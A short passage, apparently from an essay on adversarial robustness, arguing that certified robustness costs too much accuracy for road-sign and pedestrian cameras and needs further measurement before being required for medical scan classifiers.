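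Requiring a proof of robustness would be a mistake for cameras that recognise signs, pedestrians or obstacles. At a radius of 8/255, the certified CIFAR-10 network has 57.2% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. By the same calculation as for adversarially trained networks, and with all errors counted as equally serious, the certified network would make fewer errors only if more than about 54% of inputs came from an attacker. A much smaller radius would preserve more accuracy, but hardly any real attacker would be limited to the changes the proof then covered.

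Medical scans are an intermediate case. A hospital or an insurer can usually wait minutes for an answer, so it would have time to classify 100,000 noisy copies of a scan. A certified radius is also meant to protect against small changes, such as a dishonest doctor faintly altering pixels. Before anyone requires this method, researchers would have to measure how many real scans get a useful radius and how many diagnoses the added noise would make wrong.
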